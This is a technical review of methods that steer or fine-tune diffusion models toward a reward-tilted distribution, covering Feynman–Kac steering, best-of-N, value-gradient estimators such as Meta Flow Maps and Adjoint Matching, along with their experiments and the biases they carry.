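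Early selection can nevertheless make a rare output common. Singhal and colleagues steered MDLM, a diffusion model that generates text, towards toxic language, as a developer might when testing for dangerous behaviour. A classifier labelled 0.3 percent of the ordinary outputs toxic. Taking the best of eight finished texts raised this to 3.7 percent, while Feynman–Kac steering with eight particles raised it to 53.4 percent. The steering had 50 rounds of selection, and the surviving particles could become more toxic after each one. A second classifier, not used in the steering, labelled 48.3 percent of the steered texts toxic, so most of the gain was not specific to the first classifier.

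These results are good evidence that the method finds high-reward outputs. But the experiments measured rewards and benchmark scores, not distance from a known target, so they don't show whether the outputs follow the tilted distribution.

### The text-to-image experiment

In the main experiment, Singhal and colleagues steered several versions of Stable Diffusion, using as the reward ImageReward, a network that predicts how much people would like an image for a given prompt. They set λ to 10 and ran four particles through 100 denoising steps, selecting among them every 20 steps with the max potential. They then kept the particle with the highest reward. The table gives scores on GenEval, the benchmark of simple object descriptions. The fine-tuned models were trained on people's preferences between images using direct preference optimisation.

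| Model | One sample | Best of 4 | Steering, 4 particles | Fine-tuned, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 (860 million parameters) | 0.448 | 0.524 | 0.546 | 0.467 |
| SD 2.1 (865 million) | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.629 | – |
| SDXL (2.6 billion) | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.649 | 0.581 |

In the best-known result, steered SD 2.1, which the paper calls a 0.8B-parameter model, scored 0.629, while the fine-tuned version of SDXL, with three times as many parameters, scored 0.581. Three particles were enough to beat the fine-tuned SDXL, with a score of 0.599.

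However, the small model had four attempts at each prompt and the large one had only one. Generating four images with SD 2.1 and keeping the best gives 0.617, which accounts for about 90 percent of the improvement over a single sample. Selection during generation adds the remaining 0.012. The fine-tuned SDXL scored 0.676 when it also had four particles.

The small model was faster than SDXL only when the particles were split across two GPUs, where it took 9.1 seconds against SDXL's 11.5. On one GPU it took 17.4 seconds. The steered small model scored higher than SDXL on ImageReward (1.01 against 0.87) but lower on HPSv2, a preference model that wasn't used for steering (0.268 against 0.289). The result for prompt fidelity is sound, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the small model's pictures.

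The choice of λ strongly affected how much the four images differed, as the next table shows for SD 2.1. Diversity is the average squared distance between the images as represented by CLIP, a network that encodes what an image depicts.

| SD 2.1, four images | Average ImageReward | Highest ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.372 | 0.888 | 0.318 |
| Steering, λ = 1 | 0.579 | 0.826 | 0.164 |
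| Steering, λ = 10 | 0.891 | 1.006 | 0.087 |

At λ = 10, the average steered image is as good as the best of four unsteered ones. Steering is therefore better than best-of-N for someone who wants several good images, since best-of-N doesn't improve the images it rejects. But the four steered images are almost versions of the same picture. At λ = 1, the best steered image is slightly worse than the best unsteered one, probably because copying reduces the number of independent attempts and selection at this strength is too weak to compensate.

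### Best-of-N aims at a different distribution

Best-of-N does so well here that we should work out what it samples from. Suppose no two outputs have exactly the same reward, and let u be the fraction of the base model's outputs with a lower reward than x. If one of the N draws is x, it is the best when the other N − 1 all have lower rewards, which happens with probability u^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be the best, so best-of-N multiplies the base probability of x by N u^(N−1).

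Under the base distribution, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaging the logarithm of N u^(N−1) over the new distribution gives its KL divergence from the base:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

If some outputs have equal rewards, this is an upper bound. It is 0.64 nats for N = 4, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Best-of-N moves away from the base model slowly, since each further tenfold increase in computation adds only about 2.3 nats.

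The factor N u^(N−1) depends on an output's rank, not on the size of its reward. Best-of-N is itself an exact tilt, with log u as the reward and N − 1 as the tilt strength. Doubling every reward doesn't change it, though doing so can change the ordinary tilt a great deal. This is convenient when the reward's scale is arbitrary, as it is for most preference models. But best-of-N doesn't take into account how much better the best image is than the next one. It also can't make any output more than N times as likely, whereas the ordinary tilt can multiply the probability of a rare output by much more.

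In the two-peaked example, best-of-4 has about the same KL divergence from the base as the tilt at λ = 2 (0.64 nats versus 0.62), but its average reward is lower (about −0.14 versus −0.09) and more of its images are dark (6.3 percent versus 2.4 percent). This agrees with the proof that no distribution has a higher average reward than the tilt at the same KL divergence.

Kim and colleagues use the same kind of selection during generation, but without copying particles. At several steps, their sampler finds the particle whose predicted image has the highest reward and pulls the others towards that image. Their method came first in 29 of 36 comparisons with ordinary best-of-N and sequential Monte Carlo. It corresponds to the tilt only in the limit of very large λ, so it is useful for getting high rewards but not for sampling at a chosen tilt strength.

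### Proposing better candidates

In the main image experiment, the base model proposes each particle's next noisy state, and the reward is used only afterward, to select among the particles. If none of the proposed states leads to a high-reward image, selection helps little. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* changes the proposals. It multiplies the probability of each possible next state by a twisting function, a learned forecast of how well that state will turn out. The perfect twisting function is exp(V_t), where V_t is the value function. With it, all the remaining weights are equal, so the effective sample size is k and every particle is an exact draw from the tilted distribution.

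Learning this function is hard for the same reason as importance sampling. The training data are the sampler's own trajectories, and if these are far from the target, a few of them have nearly all the weight. The method therefore approaches the target in stages. Each stage aims for the distribution of trajectories closest to the target among those within a fixed KL divergence of the current sampler, which is the "trust region" of the paper's title. To reach this distribution, the method raises each trajectory's weight to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the weights more even. It then fits the twisting function to the reweighted trajectories and uses the improved sampler to generate data for the next stage.

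The example with twenty numbers shows why small stages help. Raising the importance weights to the power of 0.1 is the same as using λ = 0.1, which gives an effective sample size of about 72 percent of the draws instead of 0.005 percent. The paper reports better results than other steering methods on text and image generation with the same computation per output, and some trade-off between quality and diversity. The base model stays fixed, but someone still has to train the twisting function, which makes steering less convenient.

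In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) use rejection sampling at every denoising step instead of a population of particles. They note that existing theory for sequential Monte Carlo and best-of-N requires the number of samples to grow very large. In their method, the base model proposes a next state, and the sampler accepts it with probability exp(V − B), where V is the estimated value of the state and B is an upper limit on all values. Sampling is exact if the value estimates are, but it can be extremely slow. For a reward between −2 and 2 at λ = 10, the general bound is about 10¹⁷ proposals per step.

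The method replaces the single limit B with a lower one that a network learns for each noisy state, so the sampler accepts far more proposals. Occasionally, a proposal's value exceeds the learned limit. The sampler then accepts it with probability 1, which still gives it too little weight relative to other proposals. A setting δ controls how often this happens, and the resulting error has a proven bound for any finite amount of computation. On a two-dimensional mixture of normal distributions, the method matched best-of-N with 7 times fewer calls to the base model, and exact rejection sampling with 12.5 times fewer. On LLaDA, a diffusion language model, the saving over best-of-N was 20 to 40 percent for a fixed prompt. The bound doesn't cover errors in the value estimates, which still carry over to the output.

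### Copies and the missing reward floor

Sequential Monte Carlo is still the more common approach. In *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Zhai, Kasa and colleagues (2026) examine how it affects a user who wants four different pictures to choose from. They prove that as λ grows, the candidate with the highest reward gets more copies on average at each resampling step, and that in the limit it replaces all the others. This can happen without an extreme λ. If four candidates have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the chance that one round of independent draws returns four copies of the best is about 1 percent at λ = 1 and 56 percent at λ = 10, the setting in the Stable Diffusion experiment.

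A common precaution is to resample only when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles. Copies of a particle also separate again if enough noisy steps remain. Singhal and colleagues found that increasing the number of denoising steps from 100 to 200 made the final images more varied.

The tilted distribution explains only part of this loss of diversity. A larger λ narrows the target, but particles from one run are more alike than independent draws from that target would be, because they share ancestors. Zhai and colleagues capped the reward in DAS, another sequential Monte Carlo method, so that an image above a certain level gained nothing from scoring higher. If the pursuit of higher rewards were the main cause of the similarity, the cap should have removed most of it. Diversity on DreamSim, a measure of how different two images look, rose only from 0.016 to 0.066,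 compared with 0.706 for unsteered images. Running the whole procedure separately for each image would remove the shared ancestors, but it would take several times as much computation.

The second result concerns the worst image in a batch. Zhai and colleagues prove that no finite λ can guarantee a minimum reward if the base model sometimes falls below it, because tilting never removes an output completely. Low-reward images can therefore keep appearing even when the average reward is high. In the two-peaked example at λ = 1, where 11 percent of outputs are dark, more than a third of batches of four contain at least one dark image.

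Guaranteeing a minimum reward requires a filter that removes every sample below it. Of all the distributions that meet this guarantee, the filtered one has the smallest KL divergence from the base. But rejection sampling takes many attempts if the whole batch must be redrawn whenever any image fails. If half of all images pass, a batch of four passes one time in 16, and a batch of sixteen about one time in 65,000.

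*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* takes a softer approach that makes bad images rarer without eliminating them. It adds the average loss over the worst outcomes to the objective. The solution is again a tilt, but its reward falls more steeply below a threshold. If the average over the worst 10 percent of outcomes counts as much as the overall average, the reward falls eleven times as steeply below the threshold as above it.

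Zhai and colleagues' method, SatisDive, aims for a reward floor and a minimum level of diversity. During denoising, it uses gradients to raise the rewards of weak candidates and push good ones apart. Near the end, it replaces candidates that are still weak with copies of better ones. The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev, a widely used open image model, with HPSv3 as the reward and four images for each of 499 prompts. The floor is 9.66, the median reward of the unsteered images.

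| | Worst of four | Average reward | Diversity (DreamSim) | Images above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 8.60 | 9.65 | 0.663 | 50% |
| Feynman–Kac steering, λ = 1.5 | 9.54 | 10.07 | 0.306 | 57% |
| DAS | 10.06 | 10.26 | 0.059 | 61% |
| SatisDive | 9.39 | 10.03 | 0.555 | 55% |

Feynman–Kac steering improves the worst image by 0.94 but loses more than half of the diversity. SatisDive gets most of that improvement and keeps about 84 percent of the diversity. When the two methods are tuned to produce equally varied images, SatisDive's worst image is better by up to 0.43 on FLUX, and by up to 0.70 on another model, SANA, with ImageReward as the reward.

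Still, SatisDive doesn't enforce the floor that motivates it. Its worst image on FLUX scores below 9.66 on average, and 45 percent of its images fall below the floor. It compares each candidate with the best one in the same batch, so a batch can pass even if every image in it is poor.

On SANA, SatisDive's lead also depends on which preference model scores the images. At one SatisDive setting, its images averaged 1.39 on ImageReward, the reward used for steering, against 1.18 for Feynman–Kac steering. But on HPSv3, which neither method used there, Feynman–Kac steering scored 7.98 and SatisDive 7.74, both above the unsteered score of 7.53.

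## Meta Flow Maps: steering by the gradient of the value function

Feynman–Kac steering uses much of its computation on images it later discards. Another approach changes the denoising step itself to steer a single sample towards the tilted distribution, without selecting among several. The exact change is proportional to the gradient of the value function V_t. Several methods from 2026 try to estimate this gradient with little computation.

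### The exact correction

Lu's result that tilting adds ∇V_t to the score follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose someone draws finished outputs from the tilted distribution and adds noise to them up to time t. The density of a particular noisy state x_t is then the sum, over all outputs x, of p_λ(x) times p(x_t|x), where p(x_t|x) is the density of reaching x_t by adding noise to x. Tilting changes which outputs go in, but not how the noise is added. Now replace p_λ(x) with p(x) exp(λ r(x))/Z. Bayes' rule says that p(x) p(x_t|x) equals p_t(x_t) p(x|x_t), where p(x|x_t) is the probability that the finished output is x, given the noisy state. The factor p_t(x_t) does not depend on x and comes out of the sum. What remains is the average of exp(λ r(x)) over the outputs that x_t may still become, which is exp(V_t(x_t)) by definition. So

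p_t^λ(x_t) = p_t(x_t) exp(V_t(x_t)) / Z

where p_t^λ is the density of noisy states in the tilted process. As Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diamond Maps*, point out, the value function therefore measures how much more common a noisy state becomes when the finished outputs are tilted. Taking logarithms and then gradients removes Z and leaves ∇V_t as the addition to the score.

The same result can be turned into a rule for a single step. An ordinary sampler draws the next state from a normal distribution with mean m and variance s². The perfect twisting function described earlier multiplies the probability of each possible next state by exp(V). Over a small step V is almost a straight line, and multiplying a normal curve by the exponential of a straight line moves its centre but leaves its width alone. The new centre is

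m + s² ∇V

Here m is where the base model would have moved the sample on average, and s² is the variance of the noise added in that step. The gradient ∇V points in the direction in which the value V increases fastest, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction.

This is Doob's h-transform, a standard way of conditioning or reweighting a random process by its endpoint. The function h is exp(V_t), and each step's probability is multiplied by the ratio of h after the step to h before it. When these ratios are multiplied along a whole path, the intermediate values of h cancel, leaving exp(λ r(x)) divided by h at the start. Pure noise carries almost no information about the finished output, so h at the start is close to Z for every path, and each path gets approximately the correct weight, exp(λ r(x))/Z. For a flow sampler, which adds no fresh noise, *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable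 reward alignment* (Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) shows that half of the correction for the matching noisy sampler gives the same distribution.

### Why the value function is expensive

Estimating V_t by completing each noisy state many times takes a lot of compute. With 250 denoising steps and 32 completions at each step, one image needs about a million network evaluations, compared with 250 for ordinary sampling. Differentiating through all those runs to get the gradient also takes a lot of memory.

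Most practical methods instead use the shortcut from Feynman–Kac steering and treat the reward of the network's average prediction as the value. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) is the best-known of these methods. But the reward of the average prediction can be very different from the average reward. Suppose a noisy state will end at −2 or 2 with equal chance, and the reward is 3 near 0 and 0 everywhere else. The average prediction is 0, so at λ = 1 the shortcut gives a value of 3. Both endpoints have a reward of 0, so the true value is log(1) = 0. In terms of probability, the shortcut overrates this state by a factor of exp(3), or about 20. It also pushes nearby samples towards such states, although none of those samples will end near 0.

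Suppose a noisy image could become a dog facing left or a dog facing right. The average of the two is a faint double exposure. A reward network that scores smooth pictures highly may give this average a high score, and steering then favours noisy states that could still become either dog. The finished picture may be blurred or combine parts of both dogs. A reward for sharp detail causes the opposite error. The double exposure gets a low score even though either finished dog would be sharp, so the sampler may settle on one dog too early and lose variety.

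The same error occurs with a more ordinary reward. In the earlier two-peaked example at λ = 1, noise of strength 2, with no fading, can produce a noisy state of exactly 0. The possible outputs then form two equally likely groups, centred on −1.78 and 1.78, with an average of 0. After tilting, 87 percent of them should be bright and the average should be 1.39. The correct gradient is 0.35, but the shortcut gives 0.54, which would move the average to 2.17, past the centre of the bright group.

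*VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) analyses this error for the gradient of the plain average reward, which is close to the gradient of V_t/λ when the tilt is weak. The shortcut misses exactly the part of the reward that is not linear across the possible outputs. Late in generation these outputs are nearly identical, so almost any smooth reward is close to linear across them. Early on they differ widely, so the error can be larger. Kim found that on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a single guided step using the shortcut raised HPSv2 less than half as much at high noise as at low noise. The smaller gain matters because the high-noise steps decide the coarse layout of the picture.

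### Drawing many finished outputs in one step

Potaptchik and colleagues build on flow maps, which are networks that take a noisy state to the end of its deterministic path in one step. A flow map is fast, but it gives only one finished output for each noisy state, even though the state could lead to many. Their Meta Flow Map also takes random noise as input, so each new noise pattern gives another finished output from the same noisy state. A perfectly trained map would produce these outputs with the correct probabilities.

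To train a Meta Flow Map from data, developers make two noisy copies of a clean image, adding independent noise to each. The first copy is the state x_t, and the map has to learn the distribution of clean images that could have produced it. The network takes both copies as input and learns the velocity that leads from the second copy to the clean image. Among training examples that share a given x_t, each clean image appears in proportion to its probability given x_t, so the network learns the whole distribution and not just its average. A second training objective makes one long jump match the result of many short steps.

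A suitable existing diffusion or flow model can act as the teacher through a technique called GLASS Flows. Two noisy copies of one image contain more information together than either does alone. GLASS Flows uses this by taking a weighted average of the copies, which is equivalent to a single, less noisy copy that the existing model can denoise.

For the main experiments, Potaptchik and colleagues converted an existing flow map for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a Meta Flow Map with about 680 million parameters. The conversion reduced image quality somewhat. On FID, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones as a group (lower is better), the new model scored 3.72 in one step and 1.97 in four, compared with 2.16 and 1.51 for the original. The one-step score matters more here because steering uses one-step outputs to estimate the value function. Still,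 at every noise level they tried, the new model's value estimates were closer to those from computationally intensive 200-step simulations than GLASS Flows' estimates were with the same amount of computation.

### Two ways to estimate the gradient

The gradient-free estimator needs only the reward of each output. By the formula for the best guess at a clean image, the score equals (a_t × average output − x_t)/σ_t². The tilted process obeys the same formula with its own average. Subtracting one from the other gives

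∇V_t = (a_t/σ_t²) × (tilted average − ordinary average)

The sampler draws N finished outputs x_1, …, x_N from the map and weights each by exp(λ r(x_i)). Their weighted average approximates the tilted average, and the base model gives the ordinary average. In the two-peaked calculation, the two averages give (1.39 − 0)/4 = 0.35. With N = 1 the method is useless, because the weighted average is just the single output, whatever its reward.

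The gradient-based estimator requires a reward that can be differentiated. It keeps the noise patterns fixed and asks how each output's reward would change if x_t moved slightly:

∇V_t ≈ λ × the sum of w_i ∇r(x_i), where w_i = exp(λ r(x_i)) / the sum of exp(λ r(x_j)) over all N outputs

Here the gradient is with respect to x_t. Outputs with high rewards get more weight, so the sample moves mainly in the direction that would raise the rewards of its best outputs. This estimator gives a usable direction even with N = 1, but its average is then the gradient of the plain average reward. In the two-peaked calculation that gradient is 0.54, no better than the shortcut. With more draws, the estimator's average moves towards 0.35.

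Both estimators evaluate the reward at sampled endpoints rather than at an average. In the example with endpoints at −2 and 2, every draw is one of those two values, so neither estimator uses the false reward of 3.

Potaptchik and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly trained map and a sufficiently well-behaved reward, the KL divergence of the sampler's output from the tilted distribution is at most C(1/K + 1/N) for finite K and N, where K is the number of denoising steps. This bound shrinks as K and N grow, but C grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and images have thousands. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a practical amount of computation will bring the output close to the tilted distribution.

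### Tests with a known answer

Meta Flow Maps checks the sampled distribution directly in two experiments. In one, the base distribution has three equal peaks in a plane, and the reward is the log likelihood of a noisy measurement, so the exact target is known. Both estimators came closer to the target than the shortcut or a sequential Monte Carlo method with 4,096 particles, even with two or four draws per step. The shortcut gave far too much mass to the target's largest peak. With 128 draws, the sliced Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of samples lie, fell from 2.49 for the base model to 0.29 for the gradient-free estimator and 0.51 for the gradient-based one.

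The other test used handwritten digits. The reward came from a digit classifier, and the target was 10 percent ones, 10 percent threes, 20 percent fives, 20 percent sevens and 40 percent nines. The shortcut produced too many nines. Both estimators approached the correct proportions as the number of draws increased, but this time the gradient-based one was much better. Each image has hundreds of pixels, and a weighted average of a few random digits gives a very noisy estimate of how each pixel should change.

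These results are the paper's strongest evidence on whether the method samples from the tilted distribution. They show that drawing real endpoints corrects a visible error in the shortcut. But the test problems are small, and the researchers used 500 or 1,000 denoising steps to solve them.

### The ImageNet comparison with best-of-1000

For the large-scale test, Potaptchik and colleagues generated images from the class "tabby cat". They steered with ImageReward, HPSv2 or PickScore (another reward model trained on people's choices between images), and gave each the prompt "A high-quality, high-resolution photograph of a tabby cat." They generated 128 images for each setting, with 250 steps per image. The best-of-N results came from a separate pool of 128,000 ordinary images.

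With all three rewards, gradient-based steering with a single draw per step achieved a higher average reward than best-of-1000. More draws raised the reward further. The next table uses the paper's formulas for compute, in which one evaluation of the generator or the reward model is one unit and calculating gradients is assumed to double the compute.

| Method | Evaluations per final image |
|---|---|
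| Ordinary sampling | 250 |
| Average-prediction shortcut | 1,000 |
| Meta Flow Map, 1 draw per step | 1,250 |
| Meta Flow Map, 32 draws per step | 32,250 |
| Best of 1,000 | 251,000 |

Steering with one draw therefore takes about as much compute as generating five ordinary images, and best-of-1000 takes about 200 times as much as steering. These figures exclude training the Meta Flow Map. They also assume 250 steps for every best-of-N candidate, though the same model can generate good images in four. With four-step images, best-of-1000 would need about 5,000 evaluations, four times as many as steering. Much of the factor of 200 comes from the choice of a 250-step baseline, though steering might well still give better results, since the four-step images are probably a little worse.

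The experiment measured rewards, not distance from the tilted distribution. The samples can't follow that distribution exactly because the researchers rescaled each estimated correction to match the size of the base model's velocity, keeping only its direction. The corrections were often much larger than that velocity, and following them accurately would have needed many more steps. The researchers acknowledge that rescaling introduces a bias, but describe it as affecting only the size of the correction.

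But the gradient's size sets the strength of the tilt. With one draw, the estimate is λ times the gradient of one output's reward, so the rescaling cancels λ, and λ = 1 and λ = 5 produce the same image. With several draws, λ still affects how much weight each output gets, but not how strongly the gradient steers the sampler. The comparison with best-of-1000 is good evidence that the method finds high-reward images with little compute, but it doesn't test whether the method samples at a chosen tilt strength.

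Potaptchik and colleagues also scored the steered images with the reward models they had not used for steering. Those scores did not fall, and many rose. Images steered with HPSv2 scored higher on PickScore than the best-of-1000 images did, and images steered with PickScore also beat the best-of-1000 images on HPSv2. This makes it less likely that the sampler merely exploited a quirk of one reward model. But all three models learned from people's choices between generated images, so they may share some errors.

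For rewards without a usable gradient, the gradient-free estimator did poorly on ImageNet, and a search procedure worked better. At each step, the search draws many finished outputs, keeps the one with the highest reward, and adds noise to it to start the next step. The researchers state that this search isn't guaranteed to sample from the tilted distribution, however much computation it uses.

### Diamond Maps and stitched value models

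Holderrieth and colleagues developed nearly the same idea at the same time. Their Posterior Diamond Maps also draw finished outputs from a noisy state in one step, and are trained from an existing model through GLASS Flows. Holderrieth and colleagues say this type of training takes several hours on eight A100 GPUs, even for large models. A second design, Weighted Diamond Maps, avoids most of this training. It adds noise to the input of an existing flow map to get varied outputs, and uses weights to correct their probabilities.

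If the map is accurate, the estimators for both designs approach the true value function as the number of draws grows. This claim is about the tilted distribution. The paper's other main claim, which is about rewards rather than the distribution, is that Diamond Maps achieve stronger reward alignment and make better use of extra computation than existing methods.

*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* trains a network to predict a clean image's reward from a noisy version, without drawing finished outputs. The network joins the early layers of a diffusion model, which can process noisy images, to the later layers of a reward model, which can score image content, through a small layer that translates between them. To choose where to join the models, the method tests many pairs of layers and picks the pair for which a simple linear map translates best. It then briefly trains the combined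 network. Adapting CLIP to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium took about 10 hours on one GPU. The stitched model made DPS 3.7 times as fast and halved its peak memory use, because the sampler no longer has to differentiate through the denoiser and image decoder.

But *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* trains its network to predict the average reward rather than the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward, because this made training more stable. The two nearly agree, up to the factor λ, when the tilt is weak, but can differ a lot when it is strong. Suppose one noisy state will certainly lead to a reward of 2, while another is equally likely to lead to 0 or 4. The stitched model treats them as equal because both have an average reward of 2. At λ = 1, however, the true value function is 2 for the first state and 3.3 for the second, so the exact tilt favours the riskier state by a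 factor of 3.8. At λ = 0.1, the difference would hardly matter. So even if the network learns its training objective perfectly, the sampler can miss the tilted distribution, and the reported gains in speed and quality don't rule this out.

Kim identifies another source of error in the stitched model, which learns from noisy dataset images with a blank prompt, while the generator works from a particular prompt. At high noise, the noisy state gives little information about the final picture, so the predicted reward is close to an average over the dataset. To correct for this, Kim takes a provisional step to a less noisy state, evaluates the stitched model there, and calculates how moving the current state would change the result. On a two-dimensional mixture with a known value function, this method came closer to the target than the stitched model or the shortcut. It also did better than both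 in tests on image models, which measured rewards.

### Putting the reward into the noise

Hwang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *NoiseTilt*, object to adding a reward gradient to the step's mean. The network has learned to denoise images with ordinary random noise, and a large, structured push produces states unlike any it has seen. They argue that this degrades the images and encourages reward hacking. Their method leaves the mean alone and changes the fresh noise instead:

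new noise = √ρ × whitened reward gradient + √(1 − ρ) × random noise

Whitening gives the gradient the statistical properties of random noise while keeping as much of its direction as possible. The setting ρ, between 0 and 1, controls the steering strength. Each step needs only one sample. On a task with an aesthetic reward, Hwang and colleagues report a higher reward with 25 network evaluations than the best competing method achieved with 500.

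The objection holds for pushes that are inaccurate or too large for the step, as in the ImageNet experiment before rescaling. It does not apply to the exact correction with small steps, because Doob's h-transform moves the mean by s²∇V, while the fresh noise has standard deviation s. The push relative to the noise is therefore s∇V, which shrinks as the steps get smaller.

NoiseTilt gets a high reward with little computation, without solving the problem of estimating V_t. Hwang and colleagues start from the KL-penalised objective that defines the tilt, but they take the gradient of the reward at the average prediction, which introduces the bias described above. Whitening also discards most of the information in the gradient's length, so ρ has no fixed relation to λ.

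Even an exact correction can lead the sampler to noisy states that were rare in training, where the network's predictions are poor. *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models* (McDonald and Bartlett, 2026) addresses this for data whose values are all −1 or 1. If the reward is a weighted sum of these values, the tilted process's average prediction is exactly the base model's prediction at a shifted and rescaled input. The method therefore doesn't need an estimate of V_t, but the shifted inputs look unlike ordinary noisy data. McDonald and Bartlett randomly rescale the training data so that the network learns to handle these inputs. They can also handle any yes-or-no reward by adding it to the data as an extra value. So far they have tested the method only on small problems, such as Sudoku puzzles and handwritten digits.

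### Making the correction permanent

Steering with a Meta Flow Map requires new draws at every step of every image. Potaptchik and colleagues also use the draws to fine-tune a model to produce the corrected velocity by itself. Training directly on either estimator would introduce a small error, because each is a ratio of two averages, which is biased for any finite number of draws. Their objective removes this bias by multiplying through by the denominator. The training states can be noisy versions of real data, so the model doesn't have to generate new samples during training.

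On the three-peaked test, the fine-tuned model's sliced Wasserstein distance from the target was 0.20, slightly better than steering with 128 draws per step, though the gradient-free estimator did better on a second measure of distance. The researchers then fine-tuned on all ImageNet classes with HPSv2, at tilt strengths of 10, 25 and 50. Scores on HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore rose steadily during training, and the images became more colourful while keeping their subjects. These scores don't measure how close the fine-tuned models came to the tilt.

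## Adjoint Matching: training a model to produce the tilted distribution

Fine-tuning with a Meta Flow Map requires training the map first. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, fine-tune a flow or diffusion model without one. They treat the task as a problem in stochastic optimal control, the mathematics of steering a random process when steering is penalized. They also explain an error that kept earlier methods from producing the tilted distribution, however long the training.

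### Fine-tuning as a control problem

At each step of a noisy sampler, the fine-tuned model adds a push d to the mean of the next state and leaves the variance s² unchanged. A network learns the push as a function of the current noisy state. In practice, this network is a copy of the base model, and the push comes from the difference between the copy's output and the original's.

Two normal distributions with the same variance and means d apart have a KL divergence of |d|²/(2s²). Adding these terms along a trajectory and averaging over trajectories gives the KL divergence between the new model's trajectories and the base model's. Training therefore maximises

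average reward − (1/λ) × average of the sum of |d|²/(2s²) over all steps

The tilt's definition uses the KL divergence between finished outputs, while training uses a penalty on the whole trajectory. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* that a flow model's densities for finished outputs are unreliable, whereas the trajectory penalty has an explicit formula. The trajectory penalty is never smaller than the output penalty, because it also counts changes in how the model arrives at an output.

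The switch causes a problem because the sampler always draws its starting noise x_T from the same normal distribution, so training can only optimise the trajectories from each starting noise separately. If training could also change the distribution of x_T, the best solution would multiply the probability of every trajectory by exp(λ r(x))/Z, and the outputs would follow the tilted distribution.

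### The initial value function bias

For a given starting noise, the best solution tilts the outputs that this noise can lead to. The normalising constant of that small tilt is exp(V_T(x_T)), where V_T is the value function at the start of generation. The optimum therefore gives each pair of starting noise and output the probability

p*(x_T, x) = p(x_T, x) exp(λ r(x) − V_T(x_T))

This formula subtracts V_T(x_T), which depends on the starting noise, while the exact tilt subtracts log Z, which is the same for every starting noise. If a starting noise usually leads to high rewards, its V_T is high, and subtracting it cancels part of the reward. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the initial value function bias.

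Suppose a model makes dark and bright images equally often, and exp(λ r) is 1 for a dark image and 4 for a bright one. The exact tilt makes 80 percent of the images bright. Suppose also that there are two equally common kinds of starting noise. The first gives a bright image 10 percent of the time and the second 90 percent. For the first kind, exp(V_T) is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, so fine-tuning raises its share of bright images to 0.4/1.3, or 31 percent. For the second kind, exp(V_T) is 3.7 and the share rises to 97 percent. Overall, 64 percent of the fine-tuned model's images are bright, compared with 80 percent under the exact tilt. The next table repeats the calculation for other strengths of the link between noise and output.

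| Bright images from the first and second kind of noise | Bright images overall after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 0% and 100% | 50% |
| 10% and 90% | 64% |
| 30% and 70% | 77% |
| 50% and 50% | 80% |

In the first row, the noise fully determines the output. There is only one output to average over, so V_T(x_T) equals λ r(x), the two terms in the exponent cancel, and the base distribution stays unchanged however large λ is. The penalty formula gives the same result, since any push incurs an infinite penalty when s = 0.

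This extreme case is the usual one in practice, because flow-matching models and the most common diffusion samplers add no noise during generation. Uehara and colleagues had already noticed the bias in an earlier paper and proposed training a second model to produce better starting noise. Language models don't have this problem because they don't start from random noise.

### A noise schedule that forgets the start

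The last row of the table points to the cure. If the output is independent of the starting noise, V_T is equal to log Z for every starting noise, and the optimum is the exact tilt. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a sampler memoryless and work out how much fresh noise it needs. For the usual straight-line flow, at a fraction f of the way from noise to image, the variance of the added noise per unit of time is

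2(1 − f)/f

This is infinite at the start, 78 at f = 0.025, 2 at the halfway point and 0.2 near f = 0.9. The early noise is so strong that it erases the starting state before any image forms, and the late noise is weak enough to leave the image intact.

For diffusion models, the memoryless schedule is that of DDPM, the original noisy sampler. It is memoryless because the sampler runs the noising process backwards. Adding noise until nothing of the image is left gives a final noise pattern that is independent of the image. Running the process in reverse produces the same distribution of noise and image pairs, so the starting noise is also independent of the final image.

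The noise is needed only during training. With the memoryless schedule, the trained push corresponds to adding ∇V_t to the score, the exact correction from the previous section. The fine-tuned network therefore gives the correct score and velocity for the tilted distribution, so it can be used with any sampler, including a deterministic one. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only the memoryless schedule allows this choice of sampler. In a one-dimensional example, fine-tuning with constant noise gave visibly wrong distributions, while the memoryless schedule produced the tilted distribution.

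### Learning the push by regression

The best push at each step is s²∇V_t, and the training procedure has to estimate ∇V_t without a value network. Adjoint Matching repeats four steps:

1. Generate a batch of images with the current fine-tuned model and the memoryless noise, and store every noisy state on the way.
2. At each finished image, compute λ∇r(x), the direction in which the reward rises fastest.
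3. Carry this gradient backwards along the stored trajectory, through the base model's steps. At each noisy state, the result shows how λ r would change if that state moved slightly and the base model's steps, with the same fresh noise, passed the change on to the image. This is the adjoint of the method's name.
4. Train the network, by ordinary least squares, so that its push at each stored state matches s² times the adjoint.

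A least-squares fit learns the average of its targets. The gradient-based estimator for Meta Flow Maps had to weight each draw by exp(λ r(x)) to get the right average. Adjoint Matching uses no such weights, because its trajectories come from the fine-tuned model, which already favours high rewards. For example, at the noisy state halfway between the two groups from the previous section, with λ = 1, the average adjoint starts at 0.54. This is the gradient of the plain average reward, because the current model is still the base model when training begins. As the model learns to send more samples from this state to the bright group, the average adjoint changes, and training can settle only when it reaches the correct value of 0.35.

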